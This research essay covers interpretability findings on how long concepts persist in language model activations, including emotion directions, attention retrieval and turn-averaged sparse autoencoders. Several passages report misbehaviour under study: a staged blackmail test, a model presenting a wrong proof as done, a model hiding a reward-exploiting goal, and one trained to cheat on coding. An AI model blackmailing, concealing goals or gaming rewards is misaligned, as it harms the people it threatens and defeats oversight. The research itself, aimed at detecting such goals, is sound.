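In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence to copy, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to think about citrus fruits at the same time. At "ook", the middle token of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. Some layers showed "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the final layers, the lens switched to "edly", the next token.

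When the instruction was instead to evaluate 3² − 2, the readings at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine", then "seven", through later layers. The task stayed active while the model copied an unrelated sentence, but the intermediate results of the calculation lasted for only part of the band.

The experiment is better evidence that a concept can outlast its mention than that the model controls its concepts deliberately, because just mentioning the concept works almost as well as the instruction. The evidence for control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared.

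The trained model also seemed to react to such a prohibition. When it was instructed not to think about a named concept, a word beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. For the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. These words never appeared when either model was instructed to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as a sign that the model notices its failure. But the words could equally be a reaction to the prohibition itself. The concept was almost always present in these trials, so there were too few successes to compare with the failures.

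A model can hold a concept in mind without the concept being active at every token. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the concept reached the top of the list at any layer and any token, so a brief appearance was enough. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals together, words for both appeared at the token "ook", but neither appeared at "on".

They also tested whether two such tasks interfere with each other. When one of two concepts was among the top ten words at a token, the other was too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% found when comparing separate prompts. When one of the tasks was arithmetic, the overlap fell to 9%, compared with 29% across separate prompts. The answer to the arithmetic problem also reached the top five less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Two concepts seem to interfere little with each other, but a calculation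 tends to displace another concept at the tokens where its answer appears.

Open-weight models show a similar effect. In 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, the direction for a word was more active while the model copied text if the model had been told to think about that word than if it had been told not to. In the two largest Qwen3 models tested, this activity was present in the middle layers but typically faded before the final layer.

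Even a model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the effect, which had no clear trend with size. This suggests a simple mechanism, in which the instruction makes attention weight some tokens more heavily, rather than an ability to monitor its own thoughts. These results average over all the copied tokens, so they don't show whether the signal is steady or consists of a few peaks.

### Emotions that follow the current passage

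A person's mood can last for hours, so emotions are an obvious place to look for lasting concepts in a model. To find their 171 emotion directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

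The directions found by averaging over a whole story were mostly active at the passages that expressed or implied the emotion, even though such averaging should favour signals that last. In conversations, the active emotions also changed with the speaker. The emotions active at the colon after "Assistant" predicted those in the model's reply (r = 0.87) better than the emotions active at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

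The same pattern appeared in a staged blackmail scenario, where the researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that was less likely to recognize the test. The "desperate" concept became active as the model wrote that it had seven minutes left before its restriction and considered threatening the executive. The activation dropped when the model then answered an email praising its work.

A concept that lasts only briefly can still affect what the model does. Adding the "desperate" direction made blackmail substantially more common, while adding "calm" made it much rarer. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of activities, and scored each activity in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The original scores spanned at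 least the range from 583 to 2,465.

Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a lasting emotional state. They created dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance.

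The probe did badly on other text, which weakens this evidence for a persistent state. The passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and even those activations were weak. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

In one experiment, an emotion did last beyond the words that evoked it. In two versions of a prompt, the user wrote that a ten-year marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described plans for an anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the difference in "happy" between the versions was largest at "hard" or "good" and almost disappeared in the shared text. In the late layers, some of the difference remained throughout the description of the party, and it became large again at the colon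 before the reply.

How long the emotion lasts therefore depends on the layer. Early layers mostly follow the current words, while late layers can carry the context of a message into a neutral sentence, though only weakly. This is evidence that the emotion persists for about a sentence, which is much shorter than a mood that lasts a whole conversation.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that these directions may not represent emotions at all, but situations that people often describe in emotional terms, such as having few options left. In one example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, on a proof that was impossible to complete. The "desperate" direction became more active while the model made genuine attempts and less active when it settled on a trivial solution. Its activity rose again briefly when the model doubted that solution. Directions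 for hope and satisfaction then became active as the model presented its proof, which was wrong.

Under either interpretation, the signal changed several times during a single task. But if "desperate" only partly measures how the model represents its situation, part of that representation could persist after "desperate" drops, along directions that none of the 171 emotions covers. Peiris suggests applying the emotion directions and sparse autoencoder features to the same episodes to see whether the features stay active when the emotion signal disappears.

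### Fetching a concept again

A model doesn't have to keep a concept active to use it later. Through attention, each token can copy information from the activations at earlier tokens:

copied information = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

Each v is the information available from an earlier token, and each a is the weight it receives. Suppose a text describes a calm woman and, many sentences later, refers to her as "her". If the attention weight from "her" is 0.9 on a token whose v contains "calm" at strength 2, and no other token's v contains it, "calm" returns at strength 1.8, even if it was inactive at every token in between.

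Sofroniew and colleagues observed this pattern in 16 short texts about two people with different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. A model can therefore track several people's emotions without a permanent signal for any of them.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives causal evidence for such retrieval. They added the direction for a word, such as "lightning", to the activations throughout a user's message, then had the model report whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the word in most trials, but only at the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought.

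The researchers then looked for the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that copy J-lens directions most faithfully. Switching off the top 1% of these heads in the workspace layers cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect. In ordinary text, switching off the top heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These reports therefore depend heavily on a small set of heads that move concepts between tokens.

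The contents of the middle layers can change abruptly because the model can fetch information from earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that human working memory loses information within seconds, whereas a model can use attention to retrieve whatever it computed earlier in the text. They therefore expect the J-space to change less smoothly from token to token than human thoughts do over time. A concept that disappears from the lens readout for a hundred tokens may still be available to the model.

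### When the direction changes

A concept can also seem to disappear because the model has started representing it along another direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found such a change in dialogues, where the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotions. This was true whether the speakers were a human and an assistant or two characters with ordinary names.

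Suppose the first number in an activation represents anger in the current speaker and the second represents anger in the other speaker. While an angry user is writing, the activation might be (2, 0). When the assistant replies, it becomes (0, 2). The output of a probe that reads only the first number drops from 2 to 0, although the model still represents the user as angry.

Bogdan and Lindsey found something similar for facts about people and other entities, according to Gurnee and colleagues. The model represents a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person, and in another after the text has moved on. It can use only the first format to answer direct questions, so information about an earlier person can remain in the activations without being available for an answer.

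A falling signal along one direction is thus weak evidence that the model has stopped representing a concept. Researchers would also have to train a probe on later parts of the conversation and check whether it finds the same information along a different direction. If it does, the concept has persisted. However, a probe trained separately at each point can overstate how long a concept lasts, because it may find information that the model no longer uses.

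### Averaging over a whole turn

Some methods are designed to find lasting concepts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained sparse autoencoders on the average activation over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens in the turn. They compare this to a filter that removes fast changes from a signal. If a feature for a particular word is active at strength 10 on one token out of 100, its average is only 0.1. If a feature for the topic is active at strength 1 on every token, its average is 1, so the topic stands out.

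A feature's average strength across a text doesn't show whether the concept was active continuously. A feature with strength 5 on 20 scattered tokens out of 100 averages 1, the same as a feature with strength 1 on all 100. Der and colleagues report that features for concepts often appear at scattered positions in a text, which is why they chose averages over a method that trains some features to change smoothly between neighbouring tokens.

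According to Anthropic's short account, a language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 95% for ordinary features, because they leave out specific words. The method still worked on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in its training data.

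Der and colleagues also trained a single autoencoder on both averages and individual tokens. In the example of the number puzzle with the wrong answer, one of its features detected the error from the activations at individual tokens alone, so at least some of those activations contained information about the error. Researchers could plot the feature's strength at every token of the answer to find out how long that information lasted.

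### Signs of a hidden goal on unrelated prompts

Training can make a concept appear in conversations that have nothing to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had also learned to hide from users its goal of exploiting these biases.

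The researchers applied the J-lens at the start of the model's response to three kinds of prompt. Some touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Others asked the model about itself, and the rest were unrelated, such as "What is 17 times 23?". "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds. The two words never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the model with the goal.

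Gurnee and colleagues call this a standing representation of the goal. The evidence supports that description in that the words recur across conversations. But the researchers took readings only at the start of the response, so the words might not stay active while the model writes the recipe.

The model that showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" before writing ordinary code had learned to cheat on programming tasks, first from documents describing such cheats and then through reinforcement learning. On 40 coding prompts, the signal was strongest when the researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. It was weaker on average over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. These figures come from different responses, so they don't show that the signal declines within a single response, but they also give no reason to expect it to stay at full strength.

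The lens also showed this model's signal only on prompts that involved code. The documents alone produced these words, reinforcement learning made them more common, and later safety training reduced them but didn't eliminate them.

A concept can recur in this way without any memory of earlier conversations. Training has changed the model's weights, so the model can compute the concept afresh whenever a response begins. Someone looking for a hidden goal should take readings at the start of many responses, including some on tasks where the goal would matter. The goal may still be there even if related words don't appear in readings from the middle of a long answer.
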